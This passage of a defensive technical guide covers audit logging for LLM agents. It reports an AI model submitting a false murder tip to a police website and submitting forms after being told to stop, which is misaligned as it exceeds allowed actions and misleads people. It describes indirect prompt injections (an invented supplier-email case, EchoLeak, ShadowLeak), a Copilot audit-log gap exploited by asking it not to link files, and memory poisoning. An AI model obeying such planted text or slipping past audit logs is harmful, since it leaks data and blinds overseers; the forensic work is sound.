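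A hash is a short code calculated from a text. SHA-256, a common method, turns a text of any length into 64 characters, and changing a single letter produces a completely different code. Microsoft's guardrail record has an optional hash of the input, which investigators can use to match records. This works well if the original text still exists. For example, an investigator who finds the supplier's email in a mailbox can calculate its hash and confirm that the filter examined that text.

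If someone has deleted the email, its hash is almost worthless, because nobody can recover the text from it. A hash of the whole assembled prompt is even harder to use, because an investigator would have to rebuild the prompt exactly, including the spaces and the order of the contracts, to check it. One wrong timestamp would make the match fail without showing where the difference was.

A summary keeps some meaning but can omit the details that reveal a breach. "Answered a supplier's question about a delivery date" would be a fair summary of the mail case, yet it leaves out the breach. If a language model writes the summary, that model also reads the hidden passage, which could influence what it leaves out. Summaries help analysts navigate thousands of records, as long as each summary links to the full text.

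### Schemas in late 2026

A schema defines the names and meanings of fields, so a SIEM rule can work on records from several products. No existing schema covers everything in the model-call record, and the AI schemas are still changing.

OpenTelemetry's conventions come closest to covering prompts and answers. They always require only two fields for a model call, the type of operation and the provider. Other fields are required in certain circumstances, such as an error type when a call fails. An application that follows the conventions records input messages, output messages, system instructions and tool definitions only if someone turns them on. Model versions, stop reasons, token counts and most sampling parameters are recommended. The list of fields has no dedicated entry for the version of the system prompt or for text before cleaning. A conversation identifier is required only when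 available, and developers who manage their own conversation history may have to add it themselves.

The conventions have the status "Development", which means that names may still change. OpenTelemetry has since moved them to a separate repository (*Moved*). In August 2026, TrueFoundry, which sells software for managing AI applications, described the new repository as still in development, with support that varies between programming languages. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines an optional event that can store inputs and outputs separately from the trace, which helps teams that want tighter access rules for the text than for the timings.

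Unfinished conventions make SIEM rules harder to write. OpenTelemetry's guidance is that software already using an older version of its conventions should keep emitting that version until the user opts in to the new one. In NeMo Guardrails, the same prompt can appear under three different names, depending on the engine and a setting, so a rule written for one name would miss the other two.

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a common format for security events. Version 1.8.0, released in March 2026, added a profile for AI operations. According to lmodel's documentation of the schema, the profile adds a description of the AI model and the context of a message to existing events about API calls, data stores and running programs. The first addition is recommended, but neither is required. With this profile, the contract store's log could include the model behind each search, which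 would help a sequence rule. The profile covers details such as roles and token counts, so a team would probably still keep the prompt elsewhere and link to it from the event.

By contrast, *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, forbids raw inputs and outputs in audit records and provides for hashes instead. It also records tool parameters and reasoning only as hashes. The reasoning hash and the model's identifier are optional. In the mail case, the records could be a series of hashes with the outcome "success", because each action completed as intended.

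Sharif's reason is privacy. Under the draft, a company that needs the raw data for investigations must store it in a separate system with its own access controls, linked by the record's identifier. The format can therefore accompany a model-call record but can't replace one. It is also far from being a standard. The IETF listed the first version, published in March 2026, as an individual submission outside any of its publication streams. The second version, from August, expires in February 2027. A separate IETF proposal, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, would start joint work on a data model for agent records.

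For now, a team could reasonably use OpenTelemetry's names for the stored text and OCSF for the events it sends to the SIEM, with the same trace identifier in both. The team should expect to rename fields at least once.

### What three platforms log

Customers of the large cloud platforms have to turn on logging for prompts and answers, and the resulting logs differ in ways that matter to an investigator.

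| Log the customer must switch on | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock model invocation logging | Calling account, model, region, full request and response | Calls through some endpoints; any trace identifier that the application doesn't supply |
| Google Cloud Data Access audit logs | Calling account, network address, model or endpoint | Prompt and response |
| Google Cloud request-response logging | Full request and response, or a sample of them | Calling account and network address |
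| Azure API Management diagnostic logs | Model name and token counts | Prompt and response, unless the customer also selects them |

Bedrock fills in every field of its log automatically except the labels that the application can attach to a request. The trace identifier and the clerk's name belong in these labels, because the automatic identity field would contain only the assistant's account. AWS keeps requests and responses of up to 100 KB inside the log entry and stores larger ones as separate files, leaving a reference in the entry. A prompt with seven contracts could exceed the limit, and a SIEM that collects only the log entries would then receive a reference instead of the hidden passage.

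Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* compares the platform's logging options, and none of them records both the caller and the text of a Gemini call. An investigator would have to match the audit log, which records the account, with a separate log that records the prompt. The account may not identify the caller well, because if several applications share a standard API key, the audit log attributes all their calls to one service account. Calls made with the keys of a simplified "express mode" produce no audit log that the customer can read.

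Google's text log has further gaps, according to Google Cloud. For Gemini models, it often records the model version as "default". It omits any request and response that together exceed 10 MB. It can log the text of calls to Anthropic's Claude models only if they go through a regional address, so a developer who switches to the global address stops the logging without changing the log settings.

Customers can also save money by logging only a sample of requests, which is reasonable for measuring quality but bad for investigations. If the platform sampled 10% of requests, selecting each one independently, the log would contain all three of the assistant's calls in one task out of a thousand and none of them in 73% of tasks.

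For some advanced models, Google can share prompts and responses with the model's developer in real time so the developer can look for abuse. Google can do this even if the customer has not turned on its own logging. A developer such as Anthropic could therefore have a record of an incident when the customer has none.

For Azure, Microsoft describes gateway logs, which can include only the calls that developers route through the gateway. A team on any of these platforms can test its logging by sending a harmless request with a unique phrase along every route its applications use, then searching the logs for that phrase, the user's name and the trace identifier.

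## Recording what the model retrieved and remembered

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker's instructions are in a document, so that document is the main evidence. In the mail case, the reply shows only that prices leaked, while the supplier's email shows that someone outside the company asked for them and hid the request.

A log entry that gives only a document's name is weak evidence, because the content under that name can change. An employee may edit a contract and save it under the same name. A website's owner can remove a planted passage an hour after the assistant reads it, or show the assistant a different page from the one other visitors see. Search indexes change too. Most retrieval software splits documents into passages, converts these into embeddings and searches the embeddings. When the index is rebuilt, the software may split the documents at different points, and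 the same question may return different passages.

The sources a model cites in its answer can't replace a record of what it received. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI systems while they run, points out that the model generates these citations itself and nobody independently verifies them. None of the four vendors the study covers offers cryptographic proof of where the documents in a retrieval collection came from.

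### The retrieval record

The code that fetches the text should write the retrieval record before the model reads anything, and give it the same trace identifier as the model-call record.

The record should start with the query. In many applications the model writes the query, so it may differ from what the user asked, and a planted instruction may already have influenced it. The record also needs the index version and the permission filter, which removes documents the requester may not read. An entry such as "filter applied" is too vague. It would be true in the mail case, but the filter there checked the assistant's account, which may read every contract. The record should state the filter's conditions and the account they applied to, since either may change later.

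The search returns a ranked list of passages, each with a score for how well it matches the query. Applications often put only some of these passages into the prompt, so the log should include both the full list and which passages the model received. Passages left out of the prompt can't have influenced the answer, but they may reveal other documents the attacker planted.

*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes how investigators can use such a record to trace a bad answer to retrieved text. The software starts with the bad answer and the logged prompt. It hides one retrieved passage at a time, reruns the prompt and checks whether the bad answer disappears. It then does the same with sentences and phrases in the most influential passage. This requires the exact prompt and the position of each passage in it. If the log doesn't include the number of passages the model received, the software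 defaults to ten, which may be wrong.

Cui and Liu tested the method on two collections of questions, with five kinds of planted text and six models. They scored how closely the text it marked matched the planted text, with 1 as a perfect match. Depending on the kind of attack, average scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on the easier collection and from 0.69 to 0.96 on the harder one. Earlier methods mark whole passages, so over 90% of the characters they marked on the easier collection were harmless.

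The method looks for bad answers that repeat something in a retrieved passage, so it works better for planted false facts than for planted instructions. In the mail case, the leaked prices appear in the contracts, but the instruction is in the email. Searching for the leaked text would lead the investigator to the contracts, and hiding them would stop the leak. To find out whether the email's concealed passage mattered, the investigator would have to hide it in a separate test.

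### Copies, hashes and origins

A hash is useful only while the original document survives. For a contract in a store that keeps every version, a version number and a hash are probably enough. The company should keep its own copy of an outside email or web page, because a clerk may delete the email and the website's owner may change or remove the page. As with system prompts, storing each version only once saves space.

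The original file and the passage in the prompt need separate hashes. Indexing software may have converted and split the file weeks before the request, so the two hashes won't match. Recording the passage's position in the file lets someone trace the passage back to the original.

The record should also include the document's author, the channel it arrived through and the arrival date. For a shared file, the relevant author is whoever last edited that version, because an attacker may add a sentence to a colleague's document. For an email, the record should include the result of the mail server's check on the sender's address, because addresses are easy to forge. The channel distinguishes a contract that the legal department uploaded from an attachment that a clerk saved in the same folder. The arrival date lets investigators rule out earlier requests.

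The mail case has two retrieval steps because the orchestration code fetches the email and then searches the contracts. The values below are invented, like those in the earlier sample record.

| Field | Supplier's email | Contract search |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and time | mail-7f31, 17 November 2026, 09:41:58 UTC | mail-7f31, 17 November 2026, 09:42:05 UTC |
| Query | Unread messages | "Prices and delivery terms, current suppliers"; written by the model |
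| Index version | None; read directly from the mailbox | Contract index, built 14 November |
| Permission filter | Purchasing mailbox; checked for clerk 14 | All contracts; checked for mail-assistant |
| Returned | Email 88213 | Seven contracts, with ranks and scores |
| Entered the prompt | Whole email, including the hidden passage | All seven |
| Content | Original and cleaned text stored; hash of each | Version number and hash of each contract |
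| Author | Supplier's address; sender check passed | Named employee for each contract |
| Channel | External email | Upload by the legal department |
| Arrived | 16 November 2026, 16:12 UTC | Separate date for each contract |

The query is probably the most useful entry. The email's visible text asks only about a delivery date, so a search for prices suggests that the hidden passage had already influenced the model's first call. But the assistant may word all its contract searches this way, which can be checked against the records of earlier requests. The sender check indicates that the message came through the supplier's mail system, but it doesn't identify who wrote it, since an attacker could have taken over an employee's account there.

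### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is a well-documented example of an outside email reaching internal data through a commercial assistant. Researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, which Microsoft's injection filter failed to recognise. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material, followed the instructions, and put sensitive details from that material into a web address in its answer. The employee's browser loaded the address automatically, and a Microsoft service passed the request on to the attacker's server.

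The employee did not have to click anything. Aim Labs had written the email so that Copilot would retrieve it for questions on many topics, even ones unrelated to its apparent subject. Ranks and scores from several searches could reveal such an email, since few ordinary emails match unrelated questions. Anything in Copilot's context could leak, including earlier chats and the files it had fetched.

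The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the first working attack to January 2025 and Microsoft's fix to May. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The public learned of the flaw on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral, who worked from public documents, also report that Copilot now removes certain links and images from incoming outside content. Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations.

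SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Customers would have found this hard to check. The email would still be in the employee's mailbox unless someone had deleted it, and Microsoft says Copilot's prompts and responses are in the same mailbox, where investigators can search for them. But the company's network log would show a browser contacting a Microsoft address, as it does whenever someone uses Copilot. The onward request to the attacker probably never crossed the company's network.

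In ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, the agent sent the data from the provider's infrastructure. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the user's browser and the company's own monitoring might therefore have no trace of the leak.

To connect Copilot's answer with the email, a customer needed a list of what Copilot had read. The email contained an instruction not to mention it in the answer, so the customer could look for that list only in Copilot's audit log.

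OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes another flaw of this kind, which let attackers steal emails and authentication codes. Microsoft again fixed it centrally and told customers they didn't need to do anything.

### The gap in Copilot's audit log

Microsoft documents an audit record for each Copilot interaction, which lists the emails, files and other items that Copilot accessed. For each item, the record can include an identifier, a name, an address, a sensitivity label, the type of access and whether Microsoft's filter detected an injection. That last field would not have helped with EchoLeak, because the filter missed the email. The common properties Microsoft lists do not include a content hash, document version, search rank or score. They identify the prompt and response by number, so an investigator has to get the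 text from the mailbox.

In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio found that the list of files could be incomplete. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he describes asking Copilot to summarise a file and not link to it. Copilot returned the summary, but the audit log did not record that it had read the file. An employee about to join a competitor could have used this to read documents unnoticed. Korman says it could also happen by accident and that he discovered it that way, though he no longer had the original chat as proof.

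Korman reported the problem and noticed a change in Copilot's behaviour by 10 July. Microsoft told him the full fix would arrive on 17 August. It rated the flaw "important" but did not give it a CVE number, and on 14 August it told him it had no plans to inform customers. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had described the same problem at the Black Hat conference in August 2024, according to heise's *AI assistant*. Copilot audit records from before 18 August 2025 may therefore lack files, possibly going back a year or more.

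After the fix, Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) repeated the experiment, asking Copilot for a summary with no link or reference. This time the audit record listed the files that Copilot had read. The copy of the interaction in the mailbox also contained a list of files. This was a single test, but it was done outside Microsoft and used the kind of request that had caused the problem.

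EchoLeak and the audit gap existed at the same time. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction not to mention the email, similar to Korman's instruction not to link to the file. Korman tested only files, so his result doesn't show that the log would have omitted the EchoLeak email. But a customer who found no outside email in the log for that period could not safely conclude that Copilot hadn't read one.

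Korman does not explain the cause. One plausible explanation is that the log took its list of files from the links in Copilot's answer. If so, anyone who influenced the answer could also change the log. If the code that opens a document also logs the access, neither the user's request nor the document's text can remove the entry. Korman also notes that Copilot's reads appear as Copilot interactions, not as ordinary file accesses, so a SIEM rule that searches only for file-access events would miss them even in a complete log.

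Fixed logs can also break again. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that Microsoft's tool for building custom assistants failed to log four kinds of administrative change, including switching off an assistant's conversation logging. All four appeared in the log after Microsoft's fix in October 2025, but two were missing again by November and were still unreliable in March 2026. A security team should therefore repeat its logging tests regularly and include a file read in them.

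### Stored memory

Some assistants save notes for later conversations, such as a user's preferences or the usual steps of a task. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can reuse such a note after the original input is gone. An attack and its effect may then be weeks apart, in two traces with no common identifier.

Suppose the manufacturer's assistant had a memory, and the hidden passage had led it to save a note saying the clerk likes replies to include a price comparison. In January, another supplier asks an ordinary question. The assistant reads the note and includes confidential prices in its reply. The January records contain a harmless email and what looks like the clerk's own preference.

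*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) tested attacks like this with 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of attempts and Kimi-K2.6 in up to 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored it in only 15 of the 200 cases that aimed to change an agent's later actions. When a separate program managed the memory, the whole attack, from planted document to altered conversation, succeeded in 41% to 74% of tests, depending on the model. These tests used only later conversations that the false memory could affect, so the rate across all of a user's conversations would be lower.

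Filters for prompt injection are a poor safeguard for an agent's memory. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, find that existing defences fail to cover attacks on memory. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) gives two reasons. A false memory does nothing until the agent uses it, and a note in which the agent has rewritten a web page in its own words reads like any other note.

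In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this rewriting hides a memory's source by having six small models turn outside text into memories. In tasks from one benchmark, at least 95.8% of the memories presented that text as the user's own history, an established procedure or something similarly trustworthy. The models were not told to keep track of sources, so this is the rate without that safeguard. Filters that read the finished memory were unreliable because the text no longer contained evidence of its origin.

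Xu and colleagues therefore store the source and trust level in separate fields, which the surrounding software fills in and the model can't edit. Wording in the memory itself, such as "confirmed by the user", doesn't change its trust level. If a memory combines several sources, each claim in it gets the trust level of the least trusted source for that claim. Their software checks these fields before a risky action, and in their tests it blocked every unauthorised high-risk action. That result depends on correct labels, but the labels would help an investigator even in a system that blocks nothing.

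An investigator needs to follow a memory from its use back to its source, so the application has to log three kinds of event.

| Event | What to record |
|---|---|
| Write | Memory identifier, text and time; trace and model call; every source, with its hash and trust level; any confirmation by the user |
| Rewrite or merge | Old and new text; identifiers of all the memories that went into the new one |
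| Read | Trace and time; query; memory identifier and version; whether the memory entered the prompt |

Developers can easily lose the link between a memory write and its source. Pulipaka and colleagues explain that some memory managers run in the background and save notes after the model has answered. Unless the application passes the trace identifier to this background program, the write will appear in the log with no recorded cause.

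With these records, an investigator in January could start from the reply, find the note in its prompt, and trace it to the November task that created it and to email 88213. The merge records matter for the clean-up because the assistant may have copied the false preference into a newer note, which would remain if someone deleted only the original.

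## Recording tool calls and the authority behind them

In the mail case, the company lost control of its prices when the mail tool sent the reply. The model only requested the send; the orchestration code checked the request, attached a credential and passed it to the mail tool, which submitted the message to the mail server. The software could have changed, refused, repeated or lost the request at each step, so an investigator can't answer most questions from a log entry that reads only "mail sent".

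### From proposal to effect

Each step needs its own entry, and all the entries need the same call identifier.

| Step | What to record | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Tool name and arguments exactly as the model wrote them; the model call that produced them | What did the model ask for? |
| Checks | Each validation or policy check, its version and its result; any change to the arguments | Why did the software allow the call? |
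| Approval | What the approver saw; who decided what, and when; any conditions | What did a person agree to? |
| Execution | Arguments the tool received; tool definition version; credential; attempt number | What ran, and with whose permission? |
| Result | Full response or error | What did the tool report back? |
| Effect | Identifier from the outside system | Which email, payment or deleted file resulted? |

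The proposed and executed arguments can differ for innocent reasons. The model may give a supplier's name, which the code replaces with an address from an address book, or the code may add a default CC recipient. If an email goes to the wrong person, an investigator needs both sets of arguments to tell whether the model or the code chose the address.

Checking and logging every tool call can add little delay. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes Aegis, a program that intercepts each call before it runs, scans the arguments, applies the company's policies and stores its decision. Across 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond.

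Timeouts are harder to log accurately. If the mail server accepts a message but its confirmation gets lost, the mail tool may report an error and the code may try again. The log then contains one failure and one success, although the supplier received two emails. Until someone checks the mail server, "unknown" is a better status for the first attempt than "failed". *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording how many times each action ran.

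OpenTelemetry has a format for recording tool calls, but an application can follow it and log very little. The only field it always requires is the type of operation. It recommends the tool's name and leaves out the arguments and result unless someone turns them on. Its result field is for successful calls, so the full text of an error has to be logged elsewhere, and that text may be an early sign of an attack. The format has no dedicated field for the user, the approval or the version of the tool definition. In the mail case, a log with the default settings could show that the mail tool ran but not who it wrote to.

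### Approvals

Some companies require a person to approve sensitive calls. Suppose the clerk had to approve each reply, and the approval window showed only the recipient and the first two lines. The clerk would have seen a familiar supplier and a delivery date. An entry reading "approved by clerk 14" would be true but misleading, because the clerk had not agreed to disclose the prices. The record should include a copy of what the window showed.

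It should also include a hash of the arguments the clerk approved, so that the software can compare them with the arguments it is about to execute. Agents sometimes revise their plans after getting approval. The sample log entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) has a counter for such changes.

Even an accurate approval record doesn't show what happened next. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) replayed public workflows built with n8n, a tool for automating business processes, once with an approval and once with a refusal. In 4 of the 59 workflows they could compare, the action that needed approval went ahead after the refusal. Three never checked the person's answer, so they sent a customer a response, queued a video or published a social media post either way. The fourth followed its refusal branch, which set the status to "Approved". All four contained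 an approval step, so a reviewer who only looked for one would have passed them.

Approved actions can also fail to run. In tests of CrewAI, a framework for building agents, 336 of 672 approved actions never ran after a pause, even though the software had kept the approvals. Deng and colleagues traced this to the way CrewAI resumes paused work, and all 672 ran after they fixed it. The tests repeated 42 source cases under many conditions, including those that trigger the fault, so the result doesn't mean that half of all approved actions fail to run in normal use.

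An approval can also stay in effect after its conditions are no longer met. In tests of Agno, another framework, a simulated bank transfer was approved only if a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then reduced the balance, but the transfer still ran in all four tests with each of three models. An approval record therefore needs to include the approval's conditions and any later revocation, and the software has to check both again just before the call runs.

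In a separate test of 300 refusals, none of the three models carried out the refused action. An investigator who finds that a refused action happened anyway should probably check the surrounding software before blaming the model.

### Whose authority the agent used

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a system must establish "whose authority is exercised, for what task, through which delegation chain", as well as which credential the agent used.

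The mail server's log can't show which clerk, session or task led to an email because, like the contract store's log, it records only the assistant's service account (an account that belongs to a program). If the assistant used each clerk's own login instead, the clerk would appear to have emailed the prices personally, because services often log an agent's call in the same way as the user's own action (*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, 2025).

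Delegated identity solves this by having the agent present a token, a signed credential that identifies both the user and the agent acting for them. JSON Web Tokens, a common format, have an "act" field for the acting party. The service can then record that clerk 14 authorised the task and the assistant performed it, but only if it reads and logs the extra field, which an old mail server probably won't. The token itself should stay out of the log, because anyone who reads a working token there may be able to use it. An identifier for the token and a list of its permissions are enough.

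Neither name is the supplier's, although the supplier's text caused the disclosure. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends recording which inputs each action came from and their trust labels. Because a model combines everything in its prompt, in practice this record may list every source the model received. In the mail case, even that list would include the supplier's email.

Authority is harder to trace when one agent passes work to another. *SARC* (2026) proposes separate fields for the person who made the request, the agent that chose the action and the agent that carried it out. Under its rules, an agent has only the permissions that everyone above it in the chain also has. The sample log entry in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds an identifier for the step that led to the current one.

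Suppose the manufacturer later gives outgoing mail to a second agent. With invented values, the fields could look like this:

| Field | Clerk asks mail-assistant | Mail-assistant asks sending-agent | Sending-agent calls the mail tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Clerk 14 | Clerk 14 | Clerk 14 |
| Caller | Clerk 14 | mail-assistant | sending-agent |
| Session | A-310 | B-882 | B-882 |
| Task | mail-7f31 | mail-7f31 | mail-7f31 |
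| Delegation | D-1 | D-2, created under D-1 | D-2 |
| Permission | Read mail and contracts; send replies | Send one reply to this supplier | Send one reply to this supplier |

The session changes because the second agent runs as a separate program. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) gives this as one reason a session number can't identify everything done under one grant of authority. Retries can also start new sessions, and a single number can't show that one grant led to another.

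Mishra and Sharad, who work for Splunk and its parent company Cisco, also prove that logs with no field for the delegation can fit more than one assignment of actions to delegations. In their example, an agent works under two delegations at once, and the logs fit equally well whether its six actions are assigned by trace or by tool. This is unsurprising, since the logs lack the necessary field, but their remedy is sensible. The system issues an identifier when the user delegates the task, passes it to every agent, and records which delegation created which. A single agent that keeps one trace per request, like the mail assistant, probably needs only the trace identifier.

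Software rather than the model has to fill in these fields, because injected text could get a model to write another user's name. A blank field also needs a defined meaning. Otherwise, as Mishra and Sharad note, nobody can tell whether a person acted without an agent or the logging failed.

Companies will mostly have to add these fields themselves. *AIP* (2026) reports that the two dominant agent protocols, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for connecting to tools and Agent-to-Agent (A2A) for connecting to other agents, define how agents communicate but not who they are. NIST (2026) has asked for comments on identifying and auditing agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST's proposed project would look at ways to trace each action to an agent and then to the person who delegated the permission.

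### Tool definitions that change

A model chooses tools by reading their definitions, which give each tool's name, description and accepted arguments. Applications often fetch these definitions from a tool server through MCP, and whoever runs the server can change them. If the operator of a contract search tool changed "search one supplier's contracts" to "search all contracts", the assistant might search more widely even though nobody at the manufacturer had changed anything. A malicious operator could also put instructions to the model in the description, which is another form of indirect prompt injection.

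As with system prompts, the tool-call record should therefore contain a hash of the tool definition the model received, not just a version number, and the company should keep the definition's full text. An ordinary SIEM rule can then raise an alert when a known tool's hash changes. Most of these alerts will come from routine updates, but someone can compare the old and new text in a minute or two.

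The hash won't change if the operator rewrites the code behind the tool but keeps its definition. The company can then log only the server's address, any software version it reports and the full result of each call.

### One injection against two architectures

How much of this a company can record or prevent depends partly on who runs the agent's loop of model calls and tool calls. In *Securing AI agents*, a post for the monitoring company Datadog, Matsuzaki tried the same indirect injection on two agents. In each test, a user asked for a summary of an issue on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs. The issue contained an instruction to call a second tool, which returned a dummy secret key.

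Amazon Bedrock Agents, an AWS service, ran the loop for the first agent. The developer's code ran only when the agent called a tool, and received that call's arguments but not the conversation. A guardrail on the second tool's output detected the key, but Matsuzaki had switched off blocking to see how far the attack would go, and the key appeared in the final answer.

For the second agent, the developer ran the loop, and Datadog's AI Guard checked the conversation at four points. It rated the user's request and the first tool call as safe. It then flagged the issue text, the call to the second tool, the key that tool returned and the final answer. Blocking was off in this test as well.

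| | AWS runs the loop | The developer runs the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Before a tool runs | The developer's code receives only the arguments | A check can compare the call with the whole conversation |
| After a tool returns | A check can filter the output, without the conversation | A check can filter the output in context |
| Before the user gets the answer | A check is possible outside the loop | A check is possible inside the loop |
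| Reported detections | The key in the second tool's output | The injection, the second call, the key and the final answer |

Datadog sells the product that did better. The two agents also used different detectors, so the test can't separate the effect of the architecture from the quality of the detector. It used only one obvious attack, so it can't give a detection rate. But the difference in access is real, because code that never receives the conversation can't log it or check a call against it. Each AI Guard check took between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds, and the checks added more than ten seconds in total to one request.

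Matsuzaki's sample code also takes two shortcuts that are fine in a demonstration but would mislead an investigator reading a production log. In detection-only mode, if the AWS guardrail check fails with an error, the code returns the same values as it does for harmless text. When AI Guard blocks a tool's output, the code replaces the text but still labels the result "success".

### Calls that teams should never sample

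Teams that keep only a sample of their traces should still keep every call that writes, sends, pays or deletes. An investigator needs the record of one particular email, which sampling may have discarded, and nobody can safely repeat a payment or a deletion to find out what it did.

Sampling software may also decide at the start of a task whether to keep its trace, before the agent has chosen any action. For tool calls, the only field OpenTelemetry lists as important for sampling decisions is the type of operation, which is the same for a search and a payment. Recording tool calls in a separate, unsampled log is safer. The application should write one entry before the call runs and another when it returns, so that a crash during the call still leaves evidence of the attempt.

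This log will usually be small, because a record of an email takes far less space than a prompt containing seven contracts. It should also include searches of confidential data, because in the mail case the assistant had to search the contracts before it could leak the prices.

### A record that nobody reviewed

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. It was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages for a test. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

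Anthropic had a transcript, which it later used to assess why the model had submitted the false tip. But it discovered the incident only on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police also had a record, and Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that they found the tip in the website's files, marked as spam, after Anthropic told them about it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal, while the police called the delay "unacceptable".

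A daily list of forms submitted to outside websites might have alerted someone to the tip much sooner. Such a list is possible only if the log records which clicks submitted a form. In another Anthropic test, the same model was told to stop before the final submission, but it submitted a form several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

### The send call in two logs

The mail assistant's third model call requested the email to the supplier. The table compares the resulting tool-call record with the mail server's log, again with invented values.

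| Entry | Agent's tool-call record | Mail server's log |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 17 November 2026, 09:42:12 UTC | 17 November 2026, 09:42:13 UTC |
| Task and user | mail-7f31; clerk 14 | None |
| Account | mail-assistant | mail-assistant |
| Proposed arguments | Reply to the sender of email 88213; draft of 212 words; stored | None |
| Executed arguments | Supplier's address; same draft with the company's signature added; stored | Supplier's address; 6 KB |
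| Tool definition | Send mail, from version 5; hash stored | None |
| Checks | Recipient is a known supplier; allowed; completed | Account may send from the purchasing address |
| Approval | Not required | None |
| Credential | Token 41; may send from the purchasing address | Valid login |
| Attempt | 1 | None |
| Result | Mail server accepted the message | Supplier's server accepted the message at 09:42:15 |
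| Message number | 550917 | 550917 |

The agent's record contains the email's text and the reason it was sent, but only the mail server can confirm that the email reached the supplier's server. An investigator building a single timeline can use the message number to link the agent's record to the mail server's. Mail tools can easily lose that number by returning only "accepted" to the agent. Without it, the investigator would have to match emails by time and size if several clerks had used the assistant to write to the same supplier that morning.

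## Reconstructing an incident from the records

Suppose a competing supplier complains to the manufacturer in early December that the supplier in the mail case knows the competitor's contract prices. The investigator has the prices and the name of the company that learned them, but no trace identifier. A sensible first step is to search the text of every reply the assistant has sent to that company for those prices, in several number formats. One email, number 550917, matches. Its tool-call record contains the trace identifier mail-7f31, which the investigator can use to retrieve most of the other records.

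### The timeline

All the records below are invented and serve only as an illustration.

| Time (UTC) | Record | Content | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 Nov, 16:12:40 | Mail server, incoming | Email from the supplier; sender check passed | Email 88213 |
| 17 Nov, 09:41:57 | User request | Clerk 14 asks the assistant to deal with new mail | mail-7f31 |
| 09:41:58 | Retrieval | Assistant fetches email 88213, including the hidden passage | mail-7f31 |
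| 09:42:02 | Model call 1 | Model requests a search for "Prices and delivery terms, current suppliers" | mail-7f31 |
| 09:42:05 | Retrieval | Search returns seven contracts; all enter the prompt | mail-7f31 |
| 09:42:08 | Model call 2 | Model drafts a reply containing competitors' prices | mail-7f31 |
| 09:42:10 | Guardrail decisions | Abusive language: allowed; payment card numbers: allowed | mail-7f31 |
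| 09:42:11 | Model call 3 | Model requests that the mail tool send the draft | mail-7f31 |
| 09:42:12 | Tool call | Mail tool submits the reply as message 550917 | mail-7f31 |
| 09:42:15 | Mail server, outgoing | Supplier's server accepts message 550917 | Message 550917 |

The mail server's two records don't contain the trace identifier, so investigators link them to the other records through the email and message numbers. Clocks on different machines can differ by a second or more, so these numbers are more reliable than timestamps for ordering neighbouring events.

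A trace identifier is useful only if each program passes it to the next. When an agent calls a tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the protocol's convention is to put the identifier in the request's metadata under the name "traceparent". This name is an exception to MCP's usual naming rules, which call for a prefix, because adding one would break the connection between the logs. Record names can't replace the identifier, because OpenTelemetry recommends naming each model call's record after the type of operation and the requested model, so all three of the assistant's calls could have the same name.

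Without a shared identifier, an investigator has to match records by time, which Mishra and Sharad regard as guesswork once tasks overlap. A chronological list also doesn't show which records fed into which others. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, describes storing the records as a graph with typed links instead of a flat transcript. In the mail case, a link would run from email 88213 to each prompt that contained it. The investigator needs those links to answer most of the questions that follow.

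### From the complaint to a finding

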